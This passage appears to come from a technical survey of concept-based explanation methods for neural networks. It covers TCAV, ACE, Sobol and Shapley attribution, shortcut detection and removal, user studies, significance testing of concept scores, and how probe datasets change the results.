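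Attribution is easiest in the last layer before the class outputs, where the zebra logit is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose the weights are (1, 1, −0.5). One unit of stripes, (2, 1, 0), then adds 3 to the logit, and one unit of grass, (0, 1, 3), subtracts 0.5. In photograph B, stripes contribute 1 × 3 = 3 and grass contributes 2 × (−0.5) = −1, for a total of 2. ICE computes contributions this way. The logit from B's actual activations is 2.4, and the remaining 0.4 comes from the part of the activations that the two concepts do not capture.

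ACE uses only the sign of the gradient along the concept. In this example, the gradient along stripes is 3 in every photograph, including C, which has no stripes. The TCAV score is therefore 1 for stripes and 0 for grass, and neither score depends on how much of the concept the photographs contain.

In earlier layers, the rest of the network is no longer a weighted sum, and the analyst needs a more general estimator. CRAFT borrows one from sensitivity analysis, the total Sobol index. The analyst multiplies each concept amount by a random number between 0 and 1, feeds the altered activations into the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. For concept *i*, the index is

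*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all multipliers except *i*)] / Var(*Y*)

where *Y* is the output. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when the other multipliers stay fixed and only concept *i* varies. An unused concept scores 0. A concept that matters only in combination with another still gets a high score.

Yeh and colleagues' measure, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. A concept's Shapley value is the average increase in completeness when it joins a set that starts empty and gains concepts one by one in random order. The values add up to the completeness of the whole set, and a concept that never increases completeness receives zero. An exact calculation requires the completeness of every possible subset. The 53 concepts that the researchers found in a network for animal pictures have about nine quadrillion subsets, so in practice an analyst would have to estimate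 the values from a sample.

These estimators can give very different numbers for the same network. In a small version of an example by Yeh and colleagues, a label applies when a picture contains exactly one of two concepts, and the logit is *c*₁ + *c*₂ − 2*c*₁*c*₂, where each *c* is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The gradient for the first concept is 1 when the second is absent and −1 when it is present. If half the pictures in the class contain each concept, the TCAV score is a neutral 0.5 for both. Knowing only one concept gives chance accuracy and knowing both gives perfect accuracy, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, or half of the total. In a picture that contains both, each has a total Sobol index of 1, because all the variation comes from their interaction, which the index counts in full for each concept.

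In the film reviews, one concept contained blunt criticism ("worst", "awful") and another contained milder negative phrases. When Yeh and colleagues added typical phrases from each concept to the end of reviews, the blunt ones lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10, and the milder ones lowered it only to 0.36. Yet the milder concept had the higher Shapley value, 0.31 against 0.28. The researchers suspect that it helps identify weakly negative reviews that the blunt concept misses. Which concept is more important therefore depends on whether importance means effect on the output or help in recovering the labels.

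Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the logit. Each unit divides its share of the logit among the units in the previous layer, in proportion to what they contributed to it. If a unit has a share of 4 and received 6 from one unit and 2 from another, those units get shares of 3 and 1.

Achtibat and colleagues turned this into concept relevance propagation. They treat each channel of a layer as a concept, so they need no extraction algorithm. A channel is the set of activations that one learned filter produces across the picture. The analyst keeps the relevance of one channel, sets that of the others to zero, and propagates what remains back to the pixels to get a heatmap for that channel alone. For their picture of a woodpecker, these heatmaps can show which part of the original heatmap belongs to which channel. The analyst still has to look at other pictures to work out what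 a channel responds to, and the method assumes that single channels are meaningful units.

### The same problems as with pixels

Fel, Boutin and colleagues observed that concept importance is feature attribution applied in concept space. A heatmap method measures how the output responds to changes in the pixels. A concept method takes *u*, one picture's row of *U*, feeds the reconstruction *uV* into the rest of the network, and measures how the output responds to changes in *u*. The researchers used this parallel to adapt seven more pixel methods to concepts, though the known weaknesses of those methods carry over.

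Gradients describe only a tiny step, and they are also noisy in large image networks. Fel, Picard and colleagues argue that the noise grows with the distance between the chosen layer and the output, which is one reason they preferred Sobol indices. In their tests, the Sobol ranking was also more faithful than the TCAV ranking.

Methods that remove a feature avoid gradients but have to define its absence. A pixel method may paint a region grey, and a concept method sets the concept's amount to zero. Both can produce something unlike anything in the network's training. Removing one concept at a time can also make two concepts look unimportant when either is enough for the label, because removing only one changes nothing. This could easily happen with near-duplicate concepts. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with similarly high TCAV scores.

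Extracting concepts adds an error that pixel methods do not have. Kůr and colleagues stress that the contributions describe the network's output on reconstructed activations, which may differ from its original output. They prove that if the logit is a weighted sum of the activations, this difference cannot exceed the length of the weight vector times the length of the reconstruction error. For photograph B, the limit is 1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05, and the actual difference is 0.4. In a ResNet50, they found that the actual difference before the final layer was about a quarter of the limit.

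They also show that three common estimators give identical contributions when the model's output is a weighted sum of the layer's activations and the concepts reconstruct those activations linearly. The first estimator adds a concept to an empty baseline, the second removes it from the full set, and the third multiplies its gradient by its amount. In earlier layers the three can give different contributions, so the result can depend on which estimator is used.

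*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that heatmaps were enough to reveal biases in simple cases but were of little use to real users in complex ones. Concepts show which features mattered, which heatmaps do not, but using concepts does not make a noisy gradient or an unsuitable baseline more reliable.

### Naming and counting the concepts

The main advantage of these methods over those that use supplied concepts is that nobody has to collect examples or guess in advance which concepts might matter. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Jerseys appeared in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected. An analyst working from a list of likely concepts might never have tested jerseys.

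ACE can still miss concepts that the network uses, because it drops clusters that come from only a few pictures. It would probably miss a watermark that appears on one zebra photograph in ten, even if the network relied on it in those photographs.

A person also has to name each direction afterwards. Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to describe extracted concepts in one word. On average, 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". The analyst's choice between these names changes what they claim about the network but doesn't change the importance score.

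*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step by starting from words. It generates short descriptions for each class, such as "yellow beak", and uses a segmentation model to mark where each one appears in the pictures. It keeps descriptions that occur often enough in the class and cover the object well. A concept's vector is the difference between the mean for its segments and the mean for other concepts' segments. To measure a concept's effect on one prediction, the method blanks out the concept's region and records the relative fall in the class probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 0.25. It combines this measure with a map of where the concept appears and with layer-wise relevance propagation.

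Every concept in ConEx therefore has a name from the start, and nobody has to label pictures by hand. But the vocabulary is again limited, here to what the descriptions mention and the segmentation model can find. Because the concepts must cover the object, ConEx also tends to leave out backgrounds. Elisha and colleagues suggest that grounding concepts this way may reduce the influence of spurious correlations on the explanation. If the network itself relies on snow to recognise huskies, however, leaving out the snow makes the explanation less accurate.

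The number of concepts is often arbitrary. ACE uses 25 clusters per class, while *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on it, uses 10 by default and lets the user change this. Yeh and colleagues asked for 70 concepts in the animal network and kept 53 after removing near-duplicates. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the number by how well the reconstruction reproduces the network's predictions. In their tests with 5 to 50 concepts, more concepts generally gave a better match, so the analyst still has to decide how close a match is enough.

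The number of concepts an analyst asks for can change the concepts themselves. When the analyst asks for more, PCA keeps its existing directions and adds to them, but NMF, as Zhang and colleagues point out, finds a new set. A direction that looks like stripes in a set of 10 may split or merge with another in a set of 15, which will change its importance score.

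## What are concept explanations used for, and can people follow them?

Analysts usually compute concept scores to judge a particular network, such as whether it relies on the signs a doctor would look for, has learned a shortcut or treats some groups unfairly. Engineers can also use a concept's direction to change the network. In all these cases, the conclusion is much stronger if evidence other than the explanation supports it.

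### Comparing a network with clinicians' criteria

The original TCAV paper includes an early medical example, a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, the signs that doctors associate with that grade had high TCAV scores, and an irrelevant sign had a low score. For grade 1, however, a type of aneurysm that points to a higher grade also scored fairly high. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, which gives this result some independent support, though those mistakes could have other causes.

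Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?*, tested a small network that detects atrial fibrillation, a disorder that makes the heart beat irregularly. They cut 84 recordings of the heart's electrical activity, each about a day long, into ten-second windows. For patients outside the training data, the network scored a window with fibrillation higher than one without it about 98% of the time.

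The three concepts were irregular spacing between heartbeats, the proportion of abnormal beats, and closeness in time to a change of rhythm, all derived from annotations in the dataset. The researchers computed TCAV scores for each concept at three depths of the network, which gave nine results. For each result they fitted 200 CAVs, each using up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 comparison windows.

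Irregular spacing is a defining sign of atrial fibrillation, so most windows that show it are also labelled "fibrillation". A CAV for irregular spacing may therefore point towards the label rather than the spacing. To control for this, Jennah and colleagues refitted every CAV using only windows without fibrillation. Six of the nine results kept their direction and significance. At the final depth, the association between irregular spacing and the network's fibrillation output changed from negative to positive.

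They then trained the same design four more times from different random starting weights and repeated the controlled analysis. They classify three of the nine results as replicated, four as reversed in at least one network and two as inconclusive. One of the three replications, closeness to a rhythm change at the middle depth, does not meet their own rule that a result must be significant in all five networks, because it was not significant in the original network. That leaves two clear replications, irregular spacing and abnormal beats at the earliest depth, which favoured fibrillation in every network.

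The five networks have different weights and may really respond to the concepts in different ways, so the reversals do not prove that any of the explanations was wrong. They do make it risky to generalise from one trained network to others of the same design. The study used one dataset, one design and five training runs, which is too little to establish how common such reversals are. It also did not test the scores directly, for example by editing the heartbeats in a recording and observing whether the output changed as the scores predicted.

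### Finding shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut to test whether an explanation reveals it. Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022), in *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, trained small image networks on microscope slides of skin tissue and applied ACE, the clustering method, to the networks. They had 290 slides of three non-melanoma skin cancers and 470 slides of melanoma.

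In one experiment, researchers drew a small red square in the upper left corner of every training tile that contained tumour. The resulting network classified all the test tiles correctly. ACE extracted four significant concepts for cancer, each with a TCAV score of 1, and one of them consisted of patches showing the red square. The researchers knew without ACE that the square predicted the label, and the perfect accuracy suggests that the network used it. Erasing the square from the test tiles would test this more directly.

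A second shortcut was harder to recognise. The melanoma slides and the other slides came from different sources, and the researchers trained a network on both without matching their colours. The network could therefore tell the two groups apart by differences in staining and scanner, and it again made no mistakes on the test set. ACE found one significant concept, whose patches shared no particular cell shape or texture. Sauter and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by checking the source of the patches, which all came from the melanoma collection. An analyst who didn't already suspect the slide source could easily have missed it.

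Two other planted problems produced nearly the same explanation. When the researchers left out slides with one type of normal skin tissue, the significant concepts shifted from mostly cancerous (four of five) to mostly non-cancerous (five of six). Halving the share of tumour tiles for a different network caused a similar shift. A reader could tell from the charts of TCAV scores that something was wrong, but not which of the two problems it was.

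ACE's grey padding also caused a problem. The training images had no grey areas, and the networks treated the outline of the segment as a sign of cancer. As a result, some scores favoured the wrong class. The researchers solved this by adding random grey patches to the training images, but an analyst who has to explain a finished network cannot retrain it.

These experiments show that people can use ACE to find a shortcut they planted themselves. Sauter and colleagues judged the results by eye and found some less intuitive than work on ordinary photographs had led them to expect.

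### Testing a grader for bias

A concept can also be an attribute that a network should ignore. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) examines two networks that grade spoken English tests for second-language learners. One is built on BERT, a language model, and receives only a transcript. The other is built on Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also receives the recording. Human examiners had scored the 1,657 training speakers in the main dataset from 0 to 6. The concepts were gender, age, first language and several levels of proficiency. Of these, a grader should respond only to proficiency.

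Because these networks produce a grade instead of a class, the researchers replaced the TCAV score with 1 minus the cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient, averaged over speakers. A value of 1 means that a small step along the CAV does not change the grade. Such a step tends to raise the grade if the value is below 1 and lower it if the value is above 1.

In one layer of the Whisper grader, a linear classifier identified women with 85% accuracy and Dutch speakers with 88.5%, where guessing gives 50%. The sensitivity values were 1.02 and 0.96, so the grade hardly responded to either direction. The network seems to encode these attributes without using them. However, Labroo and colleagues report the accuracies for the training set, and this layer has more activations (2,048) than there were speakers, so some of the accuracy may come from overfitting.

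In the BERT grader, the classifier for Dutch speakers was only about 66% accurate, but the sensitivity value fell to 0.52 in the second of the two layers tested. This could reflect favouritism, but the direction labelled "Dutch" may also partly represent good English, because the human examiners had given Dutch speakers 0.82 points more than other speakers on average. Gender is easier to interpret because women and men had the same average score. Its sensitivity value in the same layer was 1.11, a slight sensitivity against women, but the gender classifier was right only 51.8% of the time in that layer, so its direction barely represented gender.

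The researchers then fitted the CAVs to the concept amounts from a sparse autoencoder and converted them back into directions in the original layer. This made the concepts easier to recover, but the value for Dutch in the BERT grader rose from 0.52 to 0.92. An auditor could therefore report almost no effect or a strong one for the same network, depending on how they found the direction.

The proficiency concepts served as a partial check, because proficiency should influence the grade. The value for speakers of at least elementary level was 0.46 in the BERT grader's second layer, so the method detected that influence. A second collection of recordings gave similar results for proficiency, but it contained no demographic information, and the researchers had to infer gender from the voice. Neither check confirms or rules out a bias. Labroo and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested CAVs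 on a known bias. Its researchers planted a first-language bias in a simpler grader and recovered it with CAVs.

### Using the direction to correct a network

An engineer who has a direction for a shortcut can try to make the network ignore the shortcut. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared two methods that use CAVs to do this. Both methods start with images from the same class, some with the shortcut and some without, so that the CAV does not pick up the difference between classes.

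The first method, called P-ClArC, projects the shortcut out of the activations. It replaces the activations *a* with

*a*′ = *a* − (*v* · *a*)*v* + (*v* · *z*)*v*

where *v* is the CAV and *z* is the average of the activations for images without the shortcut. For example, if *v* is (0.8, 0.6), *a* is (5, 5) and *v* · *z* is 2, then *v* · *a* is 7 and the method subtracts 5*v*, which gives (1, 2). Every image then has the same component along the CAV, so the later layers can no longer use it to tell images apart.

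The second method, RR-ClArC, continues training with a penalty instead of editing the activations. In its basic form, the penalty is the squared sensitivity, (∇*h* · *v*)², multiplied by a constant that sets its strength. The network can reduce the penalty by making its output less sensitive to the shortcut.

Delzer and Bender trained ResNet-18 image networks on five datasets. Four had 800 training images each, and in one version of each of these, a shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of cases, so only eight training images per class went against it. The fifth, a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, had a natural shortcut in the size of the follicles. The task was to tell early follicles from growing ones by their cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

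They measured success by computing accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of class and shortcut, then averaging the results. A network that relied entirely on the shortcut would score about 50%.

| Task | Shortcut | Before | Projection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% |
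| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% |
| Stage of follicle | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% |

Of the applied studies here, this one has the best independent check, because accuracy on new images does not depend on any explanation. The gains suggest that the CAVs captured something the networks had relied on. But the CAVs alone did not produce the gains, since both methods also involved further training, and Delzer and Bender chose the settings that worked best on a validation set. There was little improvement for gender, the most complex shortcut. In a second version of the tissue data, where the shortcut was less evenly distributed, the penalty left accuracy almost unchanged (75.4% before, 75.1% after).

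A method that does not use CAVs did best in six of the nine comparisons. It edits images until the network changes its answer, then adds the edited images whose true class is unchanged to the training data. Bender appears to have helped develop this method. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data selected which edited images to add, an advantage the CAV methods lacked.

The figures in the table also depend on labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups without these labels by clustering heatmaps, but failed to get usable labels for four of the nine datasets and versions. In some tissue images, the clusters reflected a black bar at the edge instead of the colour cast. With labels from clustering, the penalty reduced accuracy on follicles to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. So in practice, an engineer needs to know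 a good deal about the shortcut before a CAV can help remove it.

### How many concepts a reader can handle

All these uses depend on people reading the explanation correctly. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, studied this with 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The study's explanations described each class by a list of weighted concepts. The score for "bedroom", for instance, is the sum of the weights of the concepts present in the picture, such as a bed or a lamp. The class with the highest score is the explanation's prediction.

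Each participant saw ten pictures. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and had to mark every concept as present or absent. The interface calculated the scores for four classes from these answers, and the participant then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. A fourth group received ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Prediction accuracy | Median time per picture |
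|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The second column gives the share of the concepts in a picture that participants noticed. With more concepts, they took longer and missed more. For the concept groups, the accuracy in the third column is based on the class that scored highest using the participants' own markings. The researchers used only pictures for which the correct markings led to the network's actual prediction, so perfect markings would have given 100%. The shortfall of about 35 percentage points therefore comes from mistakes in recognising concepts. Accuracy was less than five points higher with concepts than with example pictures, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, and participants took less time with the examples.

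In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, after seeing how often each correctly predicted the network's output. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use no more than 32 concepts, whereas some existing methods use several hundred or over a thousand.

This limit is mainly a matter of preference. Recognition already worsened between 8 and 16 concepts, prediction accuracy was about the same for all three lengths, and nobody had to mark 64 concepts. The results support short explanations, but they do not show that people stop understanding them at 32 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues also expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer explanations if they matched the network more often.

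### Understanding is not faithfulness

User studies of concept explanations measure different things. In some, people mark concepts in a picture, which tests whether they understand the parts of an explanation. In others, people choose between explanations of different lengths, which shows which they prefer, or guess the network's label, which tests whether the explanation helps them predict the network's behaviour.

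Other studies have tested how interpretable the concepts are. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, ran a user study with control groups on a network they had designed to make its predictions from extracted concepts. Users found these concepts more interpretable than those of earlier methods. The study also examined how the way a concept is displayed on an image affects its interpretability. Elisha and colleagues report that ConEx also improved human interpretability compared with earlier methods. Such results help in choosing how to present an explanation, but they don't show that the explanation is correct. If a programming error swapped the contributions of two concepts, the concepts would be just as easy to interpret, but the explanation would be wrong.

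Predicting the network's output is a harder test, but it has a similar weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the concept weights in their explanations by regression from the concept labels and the network's outputs, without using the network's activations. "Bed" could receive a large weight because beds are common in bedrooms, even if the network recognised bedrooms by their curtains. Readers who spotted the beds would then predict the network's output correctly from an unfaithful explanation.

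The caption experiment in the original TCAV paper came closer, because the researchers knew approximately what each network relied on and could check the workers' reading of the heatmaps against that. The workers did little better than guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference in importance or judged the wrong one more important. Whenever one of the two kinds of heatmap led them to the right answer, the other did not. But a wrong answer could mean either that the heatmap was unfaithful or that the worker misread a faithful one. The workers never saw TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people would have understood those better.

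## What does a significance test on repeated runs show?

Even two sets of random pictures yield a CAV, and its score may be far from 0.5, so a single high score for "striped" is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore added a significance test, and later studies use variants of it.

### The original test

The analyst keeps the same striped pictures and computes a score with a new set of random pictures in each run, typically for 500 runs. A t-test then compares the average score with the neutral value of 0.5:

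*t* = (*m* − 0.5) / (*d* / √*s*)

Here *m* is the average score, *d* is the standard deviation of the scores and *s* is the number of runs. The denominator is the standard error, which estimates how far the average is likely to be from its long-run value. The analyst uses *t* to calculate a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the long-run average were 0.5. The test is two-sided, so an average well below 0.5 can also be significant.

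Kim and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They corrected for two tests, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025.

They report that the test removed spurious results. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image network, "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important. This is encouraging, but the researchers had no independent evidence that dots were irrelevant and judged this from what they expected about zebras.

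Published code examples use far fewer than 500 runs. The usage example for Kim and colleagues' official software uses two. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for Captum, a library for explaining neural networks, uses four random sets.

### More runs, but no more evidence about stripes

Suppose the scores for a concept average 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and are tested against 0.5. After 30 runs, *t* is 0.02 / (0.10 / √30) = 1.1, which is not significant. If the average and standard deviation stay the same, after 500 runs *t* is 4.5 and the p-value is about 0.00001. But the analyst has learned nothing new about the concept, because a tiny step along the CAV still raises the zebra logit for an average of 52 photographs out of 100. With the same standard deviation, even an average of 0.501 would become significant after about 40,000 runs.

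The extra runs make the average more precise, because its variance falls in proportion to 1/*s*, as Wenkmann and Garreau show. But the runs differ only in their random pictures and in any randomness in fitting the classifier. They share the striped pictures, the zebra photographs and the network, so they are not 500 independent pieces of evidence about stripes. Wenkmann and Garreau note that labelled concept examples are hard to obtain (a widely used collection has about 50 per concept), whereas random pictures are easy to obtain. Adding runs is therefore much easier than adding evidence about the concept.

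Reusing the same positive pictures in every run can make even a meaningless concept significant. Suppose the "concept" is just 50 random pictures, and the analyst computes each CAV as a difference of means, with 50 new random pictures as the negative set in each run. Each set then contributes half of the vector's variance. The negative set's half averages out over repeated runs, but the positive set's half stays the same and can push all the scores to one side of 0.5. With 500 negative pictures per run, the positive set's share of the variance rises to ten elevenths.

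A better check would use several separate sets of striped pictures and treat each set as one observation. If five sets had average scores of 0.52, 0.47, 0.55, 0.49 and 0.52, *t* would be 0.7. Further runs with new random pictures would hardly change this value, because the differences between the five sets would remain.

### Comparing with 0.5 or with random CAVs

Nicolson and colleagues compare two groups of scores instead. They fit 30 CAVs per concept, each with the same positive pictures and a different random set. They also build random CAVs from pairs of random sets. Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have different spreads, then compares the averages:

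*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*d*₁²/*s*₁ + *d*₂²/*s*₂)

They count a result as significant if the p-value is below 0.01, a stricter threshold than usual, to reduce false discoveries. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) describes a similar comparison with a control group of random CAVs.

The expected score of a random CAV is 0.5, because swapping the two random sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.7, for example, into 0.3. The average of a limited number of random CAVs can still differ from 0.5. If their average is 0.56, a concept that scores 0.54 seems to favour the label when the analyst compares it with 0.5, but not when they compare it with that average.

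The random CAVs also have to be independent of the concept. Captum's tutorial fits a classifier to striped pictures and a random set, then compares the score for "striped" with the score for that random set. The two vectors point in exactly opposite directions, so their scores add up to 1, as in one printed pair of 0.98 and 0.02. The second group of scores adds no information, but treating it as new data makes *t* √2 times as large as in a test of the first group against 0.5. With four runs, it also gives the test six degrees of freedom instead of three. If the four "striped" scores were independent and normally distributed around 0.5, this procedure would give a significant result about 18% of the time at a nominal threshold of 5%.

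Even with an independent baseline, a t-test compares only the averages. Suppose the scores of random CAVs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the concept's scores average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 30 scores in each group, Welch's test gives a highly significant *t* = 5.6. But 40% of the random CAVs score at least 0.8 or at most 0.2, so a single meaningless vector could easily have produced a score as extreme as the concept's average.

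If the network has no non-linear step after the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so every CAV, including the random ones, scores exactly 0 or 1. Nicolson and colleagues leave such layers out of their analysis.

### A test that shuffles the labels

Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, replaced the t-test with a permutation test. The analyst takes the pictures used to fit the CAV, for example striped pictures and pictures of other textures, shuffles their labels at random and fits a new vector. Repeating this, for instance 500 times, shows what scores vectors receive when the labels are meaningless. The p-value is the share of these scores that are at least as far from 0.5 as the real CAV's score. If 60 of the 500 are that far away, the p-value is 0.12. More shuffles would estimate this share more precisely but would not push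 it towards zero.

Pfau and colleagues also measure sensitivity without the gradient. They move the activations a fixed distance along the CAV (10 units in their experiments) and record the change in the class probability. The score is the share of pictures for which the probability does not fall, minus 0.5. They call the method RCAV, with R for "robust". It is unrelated to the RCAV for regression concepts, which vary along a scale.

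To estimate how often each test gives a false positive, the researchers paired each type of concept with a class to which it should not matter. They went through ImageNet's classes in label order and took the first one that seemed unrelated, which was aprons for colour and great white sharks for texture. They tested five layers spread evenly through GoogLeNet and counted every significant result as a false positive.

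For textures and sharks, Pfau and colleagues combined each way of measuring sensitivity with three tests. The "uniform random" test uses the same p-value formula as the permutation test, but draws its vectors at random instead of fitting them to pictures. The table gives the share of significant results before any correction for multiple testing, which they regard as the worst case.

| Test | TCAV sensitivity | RCAV sensitivity |
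|---|---|---|
| t-test | 100% | 93% |
| Uniform random | 80% | 40% |
| Permutation | 60% | 13% |

The choice of test made a large difference. With the t-test, nearly every result was significant under either measure of sensitivity. Pfau and colleagues explain that the vectors from shuffled labels are not normally distributed, and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. The measure of sensitivity also mattered. With the permutation test, 60% of results were significant for TCAV and 13% for RCAV. After a Bonferroni correction, RCAV with the permutation test had no false positives for either control class, while TCAV with the t-test still had a false positive rate of 100% for both.

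Each of these percentages probably comes from very few tests. Testing three textures at five layers would give 15 results, and every figure in the table matches a whole number of fifteenths, so 13% would be two results out of 15. Results from different layers of one network are also related to one another.

Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether the network ignores texture when it recognises great white sharks. ImageNet also has a class for tiger sharks, which have dark stripes, so stripes could well count against "great white shark". Some of the supposed false positives may therefore be real effects. The correct answer would be known for an untrained network, but the researchers note that its CAVs are often less accurate, so the result might not apply to trained networks.

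A test can also avoid false positives by rarely finding anything. To check for this, Pfau and colleagues repeated two of the original TCAV experiments. Every result was significant under the t-test, whereas RCAV found significant effects in only some layers. This suggests that RCAV can detect some effects, but again nobody knows the correct answers, such as whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras.

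### Many concepts, classes and layers

An audit of 20 concepts, 10 classes and 5 layers involves 1,000 tests. If none of the concepts had an effect, a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 50 significant results, and a threshold of 0.01 about 10. A Bonferroni correction would lower the 0.05 threshold to 0.00005, which keeps the chance of one or more false positives below 5%. The original method corrects for two tests, which would be much too weak for an audit of this size.

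A permutation test with a stricter threshold needs more shuffles, and so more computation. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 1/500 = 0.002, which is too coarse for a threshold of 0.00005. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of shuffles has to grow in proportion to the number of layers tested.

An analyst searching for promising concepts may accept a few false positives as long as most of the findings are real. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) proposes controlling this rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which geneticists use to screen thousands of genes. The analyst sorts the *J* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *j*th one with *j*α/*J*, where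 α is the acceptable false discovery rate. The analyst then finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its limit, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant.

For example, suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.045 and 0.30, with α = 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Four would be significant without a correction, and only one with a Bonferroni correction.

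Janik and Sankaran note that their guarantee requires independent tests, so each candidate needs its own random vectors, which takes a lot of computation. They also note that some directions have a positive sensitivity for every picture in the class, which gives a p-value of zero however weak the sensitivities are. They therefore also tried a method that estimates the distribution for irrelevant directions from the bulk of the candidates, using the standard deviation of the sensitivities instead of the TCAV score. In a small simulation with 500 random directions, it picked out directions that matched the boundaries between the classes. The method assumes that most candidates are irrelevant, which is reasonable for random directions but less so for concepts that an analyst chose because they seemed likely to matter.

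None of these corrections helps if the uncorrected p-values are too small. The concept with an average score of 0.52 had a p-value of about 0.00001 after 500 runs, so it would pass even the Bonferroni threshold for 1,000 tests.

### What a significant result leaves open

If the test uses a suitable baseline, a significant result means that moving the activations along this direction affects the class output differently from moving them along random directions. This is some evidence that the output depends on whatever the direction represents. The result doesn't show how strong the effect is, because the TCAV score counts only the signs of the effects, not their sizes, and the p-value also depends on the number of runs.

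A direction can pass this test even if its name is wrong. The impostor probes for "horse", which were fitted to pictures without horses, could pass if the network responds to fields and fences. A concept that is only correlated with one the network uses can also pass.

A non-significant result doesn't show that the network ignores the concept. There may have been too few runs, or opposite effects in different photographs may have cancelled out.

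Nicolson and colleagues tested whether a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, was sensitive to rulers in the photographs. Adding flipped copies of the example pictures made the CAVs more accurate and made the scores for possible shortcuts significant in more layers. But the score for rulers was above the random baseline in one layer and below it in a later one. The CAVs in the two layers were almost equally accurate, so the researchers had no reason to trust one layer more than the other and drew no conclusion about rulers.

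## How do the chosen examples and the layer change the answer?

A significance test over repeated runs keeps the concept examples and the layer fixed, so it cannot show whether other examples or another layer would change the answer.

### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues used two collections of pictures to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom or cornfield. The collections were ADE20k, with 19,733 pictures, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both have labels for the objects and parts in each picture.

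The researchers first predicted the network's output from the concept labels, as they did for the explanations in their user study. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. Dogs were important for "cornfield" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

They also used NetDissect, which names single units of a network after the concepts they respond to most. They compared the names of 123 units that responded strongly to a concept in both collections. About half received very different names (60 in the paper, 69 in its supplement). One unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Although a unit can respond to several things, only 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts they were named after.

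Finally, they used logistic regression to fit CAVs for 32 concepts in the layer just before the class outputs, once with each collection. The classifiers worked well, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it 92% of the time on average for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08, or an angle of about 85°. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

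Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors rather than TCAV scores, so their experiment does not show how often the scores would have changed. If the gradient of a class output pointed in a random direction, two vectors 85° apart would give sensitivities with opposite signs 47% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated vectors, but real gradients are not random.

Logistic regression may account for part of the disagreement between CAVs, because distractors affect the direction it finds. CAVs computed as a difference of means might agree better across collections. Comparing CAVs from two halves of the same collection would also show how much sampling alone makes them differ.

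But the pictures also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. A CAV for "bed" trained on Pascal could therefore partly represent sleeping animals.

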